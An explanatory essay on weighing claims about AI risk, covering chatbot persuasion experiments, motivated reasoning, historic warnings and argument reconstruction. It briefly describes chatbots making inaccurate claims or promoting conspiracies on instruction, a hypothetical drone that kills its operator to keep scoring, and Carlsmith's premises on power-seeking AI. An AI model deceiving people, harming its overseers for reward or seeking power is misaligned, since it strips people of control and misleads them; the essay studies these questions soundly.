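Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about science, logic and probability that have definite answers. Participants answered, discussed some of the questions with a chatbot, and could then change their answers. When the chatbot disagreed with a participant's first answer, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 71% of the time if it was arguing for the wrong one. If a chatbot is equally likely to argue for either, then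 by Bayes' rule, knowing that it persuaded someone raises the probability that it is right from 50% to only about 53%.

The truth's advantage was about 1 percentage point among people who started out 50% confident and about 17 points among those who started out 90% confident, mainly because people who were confident and right were hard to persuade otherwise. Most readers new to the debate about AI are closer to 50% confidence.

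People also needed feedback to learn which chatbots to trust. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants came to accept the advice of a reliably correct chatbot 67% of the time and that of a reliably wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the correct one 38%. Readers of forecasts about human extinction can't expect such timely feedback, though they can get it on smaller predictions.

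In a study of conspiracy theories, arguments for mostly false claims were about as persuasive as arguments against them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a chatbot. In the experiment with the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had 814 participants, the chatbot raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when told to promote the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when told to debunk it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than those against them, though fact-checking classed about 90% of the theories as false.

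Next, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by about 11 points, but promotion now raised it by less than 5. Promotion had a smaller effect partly because the chatbot sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. In other conversations it still misled people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

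### Many facts, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, shows what kind of writing persuades. In three experiments run for the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims.

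Researchers gave AI models different instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or supply facts and evidence. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear, added less than half a point on average.

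The claims became less accurate as their number grew. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

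This doesn't show that the errors persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. More persuasive models also aren't always less accurate. Among models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

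Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message from the same model, so essays and posts about AI may have weaker effects than these chatbots did. But the main finding gives readers reason to be wary of rhetoric built on facts as well as rhetoric built on stories. A reader given twenty facts in ten minutes can't check them all and may take their number as a sign of their quality. Writers on either side can exploit this by listing thirty alarming incidents or thirty failed predictions of disaster.

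### Motivated reasoning

So far the readers have mostly had little at stake. People who have taken a side on AI may judge evidence differently, because their reputations, friendships and sometimes careers depend on the side they took.

Motivated reasoning means applying different standards to evidence depending on whether its conclusion is welcome. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people want to seem reasonable to themselves, so they adopt the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would convince an impartial observer. Their wishes influence which memories they search, which rules they apply and how hard they look for faults. In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less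 convincing than women who consumed little, but consumption made no such difference among men, who weren't at risk.

The best-known experiment on the subject is from *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Every student read about two studies, one finding that executions deterred murder and the other that they didn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers had invented the results and swapped them for half the students, so each method supported each side equally often.

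Students on both sides of the death penalty debate thought the study supporting their own view was more convincing and better conducted. Many could explain exactly what was wrong with the other one. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had become more in favour of the death penalty and opponents more against it.

This last result is the least secure. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993), Arthur Miller and colleagues found that people reported becoming more extreme when asked how their views had changed, but attitudes measured before and after showed little sign of it. People may feel that arguing has strengthened their views even if it hasn't changed them.

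For *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments about gun control and affirmative action and asked them to be even-handed. The students rated arguments on their own side as stronger. They spent longer on opposing arguments, but used much of that time to think of objections. When they chose what to read knowing only which organisation each argument came from, they tended to pick organisations they agreed with. Views became more extreme mainly among students who knew most about politics or felt most strongly.

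Later research gives a more favourable picture of readers. In the essay *The Fairest Test*, a researcher who wanted to give Taber and Lodge's theory its "most generous possible test" recalls that earlier studies of misinformation had kept finding a different pattern, in which people's beliefs often moved towards the evidence, even among the sceptical. Motivated reasoning may slow this movement more often than it reverses it.

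### Are clever people more biased?

Kunda's account has an uncomfortable implication. If people need a respectable justification for what they want to believe, those who are better at reasoning should be better at producing one. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), using a table of numbers that is easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of the task with these invented figures:

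| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

The table favours gun control, because crime increased in 75% of the cities that had it and 84% of those that didn't. At a glance gun control looks harmful, because the table includes more cities with it, and so more where crime increased (223, against 107 without it).

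Kahan and colleagues gave some people a table of numbers about gun control and others the same numbers about a skin cream. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version. On gun control, they did better only when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were the most divided by party. The result became popular with commentators, perhaps because people on either side can use it to explain why intelligent people disagree with them.

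Kahan and colleagues' finding that people who are better with numbers show more politically motivated reasoning hasn't held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and one of his co-authors had objected that the samples in earlier failed replications were too small and unrepresentative, so Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people from a representative American panel, twice as many as in the original study, on gun control and four other divisive topics.

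More numerate people were more accurate whether or not the correct answer suited them. People were also 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer favoured their political side. So there is decent evidence that politics distorts how people read data, but much weaker evidence that mathematical skill makes the distortion worse. A critic in the AI debate can't dismiss an expert's calculation by saying that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves.

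### How an honest reader can look biased

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raise a more basic objection to many of these experiments. When researchers switch a study's result but keep its method the same, they change how welcome the study is, but they also change other things, such as how well it fits what the reader already believes. A person with good reasons for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, just as a cook should conclude that a thermometer is broken if it reads 60°C in boiling water.

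Bayes' rule shows how much this can explain. Suppose a study reports that a new AI model deceives its makers. A sound study gets the answer right 95% of the time, and a flawed one reports deception half the time whatever the truth is. With these invented figures, four readers would respond as follows:

| Reader | Belief that the model deceives, before | Chance they give the method of being sound | Chance that the study is sound, given its result | Belief that the model deceives, after |
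|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 90% | 70% | 80% | 98% |
| Sceptical | 10% | 70% | 40% | 33% |
| Sceptical, and has seen many such studies fail | 10% | 10% | 3% | 12% |
| Sceptical, and marks the method down from 70% because the result is unwelcome | 10% | 10% | 3% | 12% |

The readers in the top two rows have the same opinion of the method and make no mistakes, yet one concludes that the study is probably sound and the other that it is probably flawed. Lord, Ross and Lepper saw the same pattern in their students' ratings, so those ratings alone can't establish bias. Only the reader in the bottom row is biased, but every number in that row matches the one above, so an observer who saw only the answers couldn't tell the experienced reader from the prejudiced one.

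Both readers in the top two rows become more worried, because the result has a likelihood ratio of about 4.4 for each of them. If an equally trustworthy study then found no deception, both would return to their original level of worry. Simple Bayesian readers who agree about the method therefore shouldn't move apart after seeing the same mixed evidence, though more complicated Bayesian models sometimes justify doing so. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), by Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, shows that two people can reasonably move in opposite directions if they hold different background beliefs about what would produce the evidence.

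On the Cultural Cognition Project website, Kahan distinguishes judging evidence by its fit with one's politics from judging it by its fit with one's earlier beliefs. The two usually coincide because people's politics and beliefs go together. Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate them statistically by controlling for what people already believed about each topic, and political identity still made a difference of about 8 points. This is some of the better evidence that motivation plays a part, though a few questions can't capture everything a person believes.

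### What to expect from each side

These experiments were about the death penalty, guns and taxes, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork. It also isn't obvious what people want to be true about AI. Hardly anyone hopes for human extinction, but a researcher who has warned of it for twenty years may want to have been right, and so may a columnist who has mocked the warnings. Others want to keep their friends' respect or a well-paid job.

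If the findings carry over, both sides will look harder for faults in unwelcome results. Sceptics will ask whether researchers prompted a model to misbehave in a test, and people worried about AI will ask whether a model that behaved well recognised the test. Both are good questions, but it is biased to ask them only about unwelcome results. This bias is hard to notice in oneself because each objection may be correct.

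Each side will also tend to mistake the other's honest disagreement for bias, although unbiased people who start from very different probabilities can stay far apart. Calling someone a motivated reasoner requires evidence of a double standard. For example, a critic might reject a small survey of AI researchers because few people replied, then cite an equally small one with the opposite result.

### Habits that have been shown to help

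Trying to be fair doesn't achieve much by itself. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment, but told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Telling students to be objective had no noticeable effect, while those who considered the opposite no longer favoured the study that supported their own side.

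The researchers measured bias, not accuracy, and the habit could in principle go too far. In the table of four readers, the unbiased sceptic gives the study a 40% chance of being sound, but would have given it 80% if it had found no deception. Some difference is justified, so a reader who removed all of it would treat a surprising result like an ordinary one. A more exact version of the habit is to judge the method before looking at the result. A reader can cover up a new safety test's findings, decide how much they would trust the test either way, and then look.

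Considering the opposite can also reduce the influence of a number someone has just heard. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or a low price. Their estimates moved towards that price, but less so if the researchers first asked them what might be wrong with it. Someone who has just heard a famous scientist put p(doom) at 50% could likewise list reasons why that may be too high or too low before making their own estimate.

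Two or three reasons may be enough. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reports that asking people for ten ways an event could have turned out differently made the actual outcome seem more inevitable. People struggled to think of ten, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many.

Detailed information seems to help readers more than extra effort does. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments on people's tendency to follow their party's position. Giving people information about the policy weakened that tendency, but getting them to think harder did not. A reader who suspects that they are siding with their friends about a new AI incident will probably gain more from reading the incident report for ten minutes than from thinking about the headline for another hour.

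Readers who use a chatbot to explore the debate can ask it for the best accurate case on each side. In the study of conspiracy theories, a similar instruction made the chatbot much worse at promoting false claims but left it about as good at correcting them. After participants in the GPT-4o experiment were told in a second conversation that they had been misled and were given rebuttals of the false claims, their belief in the conspiracy fell by 15 points, to slightly below its starting level.

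## Past warnings and reassurances compared with what happened

Experiments on persuasion can't show whether a warning about the future is true, but enough time has passed to check older warnings about other dangers. Some of the vivid ones were right and some were wrong, and the same is true of the dry ones.

### Two vivid books

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about pesticides, opens with a fable about an American farming town. A white powder falls on the roofs and fields. Some weeks later the birds have gone, the streams have no fish, and children fall ill at play and die within hours. Carson then tells readers that the town doesn't exist and that she knows of no community that has suffered all these misfortunes, but that each has happened somewhere. Like a detailed scenario, the fable combines individually plausible events into a whole that is much less plausible.

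The chapters that follow differ in that readers can follow the reasoning step by step. Harvard Health's *Silent Spring at 50* counts more than 500 citations in Carson's list of sources. Towns sprayed their elms with DDT to kill the beetles that spread Dutch elm disease. The leaves fell, earthworms ate them and stored the DDT, and robins ate the earthworms. Eleven large worms could hold enough DDT to kill a robin, and a robin can eat that many in about eleven minutes. On one sprayed university campus in Michigan, the number of adult robins fell from an estimated 370 to two or three dozen.

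Carson had less direct evidence about bald eagles. Charles Broley, a retired banker who put identifying bands on young eagles in Florida, used to find about 125 active nests a year on one stretch of coast. In 1957 he found 43 occupied nests and eight eaglets, and in 1958 he found only one eaglet. Carson wrote that the cause was "not yet definitely known", but she suspected DDT. Aircraft had repeatedly sprayed it over the marshes where the eagles fed. She also cited experiments in which quail that ate DDT laid fertile eggs, most of which failed to hatch.

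Rachel Carson was right about the eagles. According to Reason's *Silent Spring at 40* (2002), a critical account, some researchers concluded in the late 1960s that DDT thinned the eggshells of eagles and falcons, and the US government banned it in 1972. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *America's Bald Eagle Population Continues to Soar* (2021) reports that known nesting pairs outside Alaska and Hawaii rose from a low of 417 in 1963 to more than 71,400 in recent years. The department credits legal protection and conservation work as well as the ban, so the recovery alone doesn't show how much harm DDT had done. The eggshell evidence is more specific, and even some of Carson's opponents accept it, including the writer Matt Ridley, who blames Carson and her followers for a resurgence of malaria.

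Carson was wrong about robins, which she also said were on the verge of extinction. Tierney points out in *Rachel Carson's bad science* that volunteers had counted large numbers of robins before Carson's book appeared. Her figures came from heavily sprayed places, so they couldn't show what was happening to robins elsewhere. Tierney adds that the cancer epidemic she feared never came. The fable predicted DDT's effects on birds more accurately than its effects on people.

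The biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The first chapter describes the hot night when he came to understand the population explosion "emotionally", as he and his family rode through a crowded Delhi slum in a flea-ridden taxi. The streets would have looked the same whether or not India was about to run out of food.

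Ehrlich also wrote that the world's population had once taken about 1,000 years to double, then 200, then 80, and was now on course to double in 37. This part of his forecast was roughly right, since the population rose from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011. His weak premise was that farmers couldn't keep up. In the year the book came out, Indian farmers growing new varieties of wheat harvested about a third more than their previous record. Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, around a hundredth of the number he had forecast. The world's death rate fell, although he had written that nothing could prevent a substantial rise.

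False alarms can do harm too. Ehrlich called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". After he died in 2026, a leading scientific journal published a tribute calling him a visionary. Demsas (2026) objected in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that his vision had included pressing India to sterilise men who had several children.

Ehrlich also lost a famous bet with the economist Julian Simon. In 1980 he bet that the price of a collection of five metals, after inflation, would rise by 1990. It fell by more than half, and many people took this as proof that human ingenuity overcomes scarcity. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) examined prices for the same metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most ten-year bets, by a wide margin. That period contains only about ten separate decades, but it is still much better evidence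 than a single decade.

Metal prices don't measure hunger, so the finding doesn't support the famine forecast, and Ehrlich's losing the bet was little evidence against it. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* argues that a bet means something because both sides accept the measure beforehand. Simon and Ehrlich did agree on a measure, but it was the price of metals over one decade.

### Two sober calculations

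Two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Frisch and Peierls (1940), told the British government in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that an atomic bomb was possible. They explained in flat prose that it would need a minimum amount, the critical size, of a rare form of uranium, and that separating this uranium would be slow but feasible. They warned that wind would spread radioactive material, killing many civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use.

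They also described the weak point in their case. Most of their conclusions relied on well-established physics, but the critical size, which they put at about a pound, came from unconfirmed theory. If it were much larger, the bomb would be harder to build. They proposed separating a small amount of uranium to settle the question.

Frisch and Peierls were right to doubt their estimate of the critical mass. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times their estimate of 600 grams. They were also too optimistic in thinking that separation might take only months, and Germany, which they feared might be building a bomb, never came close to building one. But the bomb was possible, and the memorandum led to the British programme that later merged with the American one. The memorandum was sober in tone, but its largest error made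 the bomb look easier to build than it was, which probably made the memorandum more persuasive.

Another calculation fared worse. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula for the world's population in the journal *Science*. If t is the date in years, it is:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula makes the population infinite on 13 November 2026, when the bracket reaches zero. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, quotes the scientists' claim that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". For 2000 the formula gives 6.9 billion people, not far above the actual 6.1 billion, but for 2020 it gives nearly 27 billion, when there were fewer than 8 billion. People had begun to have fewer children, which the formula didn't allow for. The faster pattern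 in the timeline model behind *AI 2027* also reaches infinity at a fixed date, and even if such a curve roughly matched the data for forty years, that would not show that it would continue.

### What Rutherford called moonshine

Reassurances can be as wrong as warnings. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". On 2 December 1942, physicists in Chicago ran the first nuclear chain reaction.

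According to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, which he called "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". He was right about that method but wrong to extend the conclusion to every method. Some reports made the claim stronger. *Marsh of Science* (1933), a short cable in New Zealand's *Evening Star*, reported that experiments had proved hopes of getting energy from atoms to be moonshine, without mentioning which experiments.

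Rutherford may not have believed his own statement. The historian John Jenkin suggests that he knew nuclear energy might be possible and deliberately played it down because he feared it would lead to a terrible weapon. If so, his authority made the statement more convincing but no better as evidence.

The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that he was thinking about Rutherford's remark when he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe what happened next in "When Leo Szilard Saw the Future", a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea was "Nuts!" When pressed for a number, he put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. His fellow physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even a great expert's first intuition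 about a drastic change may be a poor guide.

This is a reasonable lesson, but their account skips from Szilard's idea in 1933 to Fermi's answer in 1939. In between, chemists had discovered that uranium nuclei can split. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains on the blog Nuclear Secrecy that when Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, he had no evidence that any element would behave as he needed, and his scheme relied partly on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. Wellerstein thinks dismissing the scheme would have been reasonable then. Saying "Nuts!" in 1939 was much less reasonable. To judge a sceptic who turned out to be wrong, a reader has to know what evidence was available at the time.

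### Two forecasts about AI and a test that never happened

AI has its own history of mistaken forecasts. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 machines still could not do most human jobs. Simon had some evidence for his forecast, since a program he had helped to write had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on logic. But proofs were much easier for computers of the time than recognising a cup or walking across a room, so success at logic was weak evidence about work in general.

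The mathematician James Lighthill erred in the other direction. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), written for the council that funded British science, he found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program must search multiplies at every step, so a method that works on a toy problem can fail on a real one. This was a fair criticism of the programs he saw. But he also expected research to divide over the next 25 years between industrial automation and the study of the brain, with little future for the work meant to connect them. British funders cut their support. Today's general-purpose models came from training large networks on data, a method that hardly appeared in the programs he reviewed.

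Simon and Lighthill both wrote soberly, and both projected too far from the programs of their time, Simon from their abilities and Lighthill from their limits.

A more recent story persuaded people because it seemed to report an experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed its operator when the operator forbade a strike. After its makers trained it not to do that, he said, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. News organisations around the world reported this as a test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

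The story makes a sensible point as a thought experiment: a system rewarded only for hitting targets has no incentive to respect anything else. But like the parable of the dragons, it provides no evidence of how a real system would behave. Someone who had raised their estimate of the danger from 10% to 20% because of the story should have gone back to 10% after learning that there had been no test, not down to 5%, because the lack of a test doesn't make the danger less likely. A reader who had asked how many times the Air Force ran the simulation, and where it had published the results, would have become suspicious sooner.

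### Why a heeded warning can look false

Many warnings take the form "if nobody acts, something terrible will happen". If people act and nothing terrible happens, the warning looks like a false alarm whether or not it was one. Mann (2018), in *'Silent Spring & Other Writings' Review*, remarks that Carson's book now seems to come from a vanished world, and that the book is largely the reason that world vanished.

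The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is harder to judge. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The fault was real. In the 1990s, some shop tills crashed when they read credit cards that expired in 2000. In early 2000, a laboratory computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Nobody knows how many worse failures the repairs prevented.

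Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would have caused serious disruption, and then learns that a country had no serious disruption at New Year. How much this should change the reader's estimate depends on whether that country had repaired its computers.

| Country with a quiet New Year | Chance of this if the danger was real | Chance of this if it was not | Reader's new probability |
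|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired its computers | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| Made no repairs | 10% | 99% | 9% |

The fact that systems worked after Y2K repairs is almost no evidence of whether the warnings were right, so the more informative comparison is with people who did little. Italy and Russia, for example, spent far less than the United States or Britain and had few problems. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin used such comparisons to argue that much of the spending was unnecessary. The comparisons are good evidence against the most alarming forecasts but weaker evidence against more modest ones, because countries that did little often relied less on old custom-built software and could buy products that manufacturers had already corrected for other customers.

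Engineers could also run a better test in advance, by setting the clock on an unrepaired copy of a bank's system to 2000 and seeing what failed. An AI company that finds and removes a dangerous ability could likewise keep the original model in isolation and let outsiders test it. Without such a test, sceptics can say there was never any danger, and the company can take credit for averting it.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller ones. People did not go on to mass-produce deceptive text with GPT-2, which suggests that the fear was exaggerated for that model, though not necessarily for much more capable ones.

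Forecasters can also excuse a bad forecast by saying that people listened to their warning. This excuse is valid only if the forecaster said beforehand that action could prevent the harm, and people then took action capable of preventing it. Ehrlich can't use it, because he wrote that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs".

### The cases nobody remembers

The cases described so far are well known, which makes them a poor sample. People forget most false alarms because nothing happened. They also overlook most successful prevention, such as a bridge that stayed up because an engineer strengthened it after a warning. Even large errors by official experts can be forgotten. Few people now recall the 1976 Team B exercise, in which a panel of outsiders exaggerated Soviet military strength.

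When people remember only some past warnings, they could miss a real difference in reliability between vivid and sober ones. Suppose 20 of 200 vivid warnings were right, and 60 of 200 sober ones. If people remember 10 right and 10 wrong vivid warnings, and 6 right and 6 wrong sober ones, both styles will seem to be right half the time, even though the sober warnings were right three times as often. These numbers are invented, and others could make the vivid warnings more reliable.

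A better study would collect all warnings of a given kind before anyone knew the outcomes, but checking a list of supposed false alarms is more practical. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner did this for the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They examined 88 alleged cases of needless action on health or environmental dangers and judged only four to be clear false alarms, including the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976. This shows that a long list of "failed scares" may shrink when someone checks it, but not that 95% of warnings are right. The list came from critics of regulation, not from a search for every warning, and in many of the other cases the evidence was still unsettled or nobody had regulated anything.

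### If past doomsayers were wrong

A common reply to warnings about AI is that people have predicted the end of the world for centuries and it hasn't happened. Edgy Optimist's *False Prophets of Doom*, an essay on Ehrlich's death, calls his forecast "utterly wrong", and other examples are easy to find. This inductive argument has some force, because if warnings of catastrophe usually turn out wrong, a reader who knows nothing else about a new one should expect the same of it.

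Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much past false alarms should count against a new warning. If n earlier warnings of the same kind have all failed, and we know nothing else that bears on the next one, the chance that it will come true is 1 ÷ (n + 2). After 20 failures this is about 4.5%, close to the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. After 200 failures it is about 0.5%, so a long run of false alarms justifies a low estimate but not an estimate of zero.

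The result also depends on which warnings count as the same kind. Ehrlich's forecast failed because farmers grew more food, which has no bearing on whether people can control a superhuman AI. A prophet who calculated the date of the apocalypse from scripture has even less in common with an engineer who reports that a model broke out of its test environment. But Ehrlich and von Foerster both extended a trend without allowing for how people would respond to it, and a forecast about AI could have the same weakness. Readers can check for this specific fault, and finding it is more useful than knowing how many past prophets were wrong.

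Nobody survives to record a prediction of extinction that comes true. Suppose the inhabitants of 1,000 planets build a dangerous technology and argue about whether it will kill them. On 100 of the planets, it does. Historians on each of the other 900 can correctly say that every past warning of extinction was false. They could say the same if 900 planets had died and 100 had survived, so survivors can't tell from their record of false warnings whether the technology killed 100 planets or 900.

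Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer from our survival about past dangers. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that people will tend to underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented their own existence. But John Leslie describes a prisoner facing fifty expert marksmen who all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed any other result, yet could still sensibly suspect that they missed on purpose. By similar reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the dangers we have faced weren't extreme.

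That evidence applies only to the kinds of danger we have already faced. Humans have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for some 200,000 years. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this record to calculate in 2019 that natural causes almost certainly have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out in any given year. We have no comparable record of living alongside superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that the Earth's failure to explode was only weak evidence against nuclear reactors being possible, because engineers can deliberately arrange atoms to split.

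AI failures short of extinction are more informative, because people survive to study them. Their number and severity would be evidence for both sides. People who expect a capable system to behave well until it can win a conflict with humans need separate evidence for that. Without it, a record of few, minor failures will seem to support their view as much as a record of many serious ones.

The fact that experts once dismissed nuclear energy doesn't show that sceptics are wrong about AI, either. Rutherford's mistake doesn't make an AI catastrophe more likely, and experts have also dismissed many ideas that never worked.

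## Rebuilding the argument behind a text

The record of past warnings and reassurances can't settle whether a new one is right, so a reader has to examine the argument itself. Most essays and speeches mix their argument with jokes, stories and insults, and leave parts of it out. Reconstructing the argument means restating it as numbered premises and a conclusion, including the premises the writer left unstated.

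### Six steps

In 2016 someone asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, about AI wiping out humanity. He answered with a question: "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He then asked whether they wouldn't turn the computers off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote this reply. Schmidt asserted nothing, but a listener who answers yes to both questions has accepted an argument. Six steps bring it into view:

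1. Find the conclusion by asking what the speaker wants people to believe or do. Schmidt wanted people to believe that AI won't wipe out humanity.
2. List the stated premises. His are that people would notice and that they would switch the computers off.
3. Supply the missing premises, choosing the most plausible ones that the speaker would probably accept. People would have to notice in time, and switching off would have to work.
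4. Replace loaded words with neutral ones.
5. Check whether the premises, if true, would establish the conclusion or at least make it probable.
6. Mark each premise as observed, inferred or assumed.

Schmidt's argument then looks like this:

1. If an AI system began to kill off humanity, people would notice while they could still stop it.
2. They would decide to switch it off.
3. They would manage to switch off every copy.
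4. Therefore no AI system will kill off humanity.

The conclusion follows, but it depends heavily on "while they could still stop it" and "every copy". Schmidt never mentioned either or gave evidence for them, so a reader should mark both as assumed, though they might still be true. Schmidt later came to think that AI poses an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it.

Loaded words are easy to spot in an opponent's writing. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptic's talk, helpfully lists the premises that the philosopher Nick Bostrom needs for his argument about superintelligent AI. It also calls Bostrom's view "alarmist" and says his imagined machine has "hypergoals". A reader can replace "hypergoals" with "goals" without losing anything. If changing the wording makes an argument much weaker, the wording was probably taking the place of a premise.

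One sentence may also contain two premises that need separate marks. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reduces a view common among people who work on AI safety to three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Williams points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Someone could accept that AI will increasingly help to build AI and still doubt that the process will take only a few years.

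The last step is to classify each premise as observed if someone has seen or measured what it describes, inferred if it needs a further argument from observations, or assumed if the writer gives no support for it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did something similar with Jacob Coxon's resignation post in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He calls some of Coxon's claims true and others speculative, and separates what Coxon was in a position to know from what lay outside his expertise. He trusts Coxon on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking, but not on whether humans might be gone in five years.

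### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did much of this work for his readers in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. His argument's conclusion is that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and he estimated how likely each premise was if all the earlier ones were true.

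The table shortens his premises. The last column is a judgement about how each one was supported in 2021.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems, at an affordable cost, by 2070 | 65% | 65% | Inferred from progress in AI and computing |
| There will be strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | Inferred from how useful they would be |
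| It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Inferred from faults in simpler systems |
| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% | Inferred from the previous premise and from how people handle risky technology |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Largely assumed, since there is no comparable case |
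| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | A value judgement |

The result is about 5%. None of the premises is an observation, which is normal for a forecast. The premise with the least support is also one of the two that Carlsmith thought least likely.

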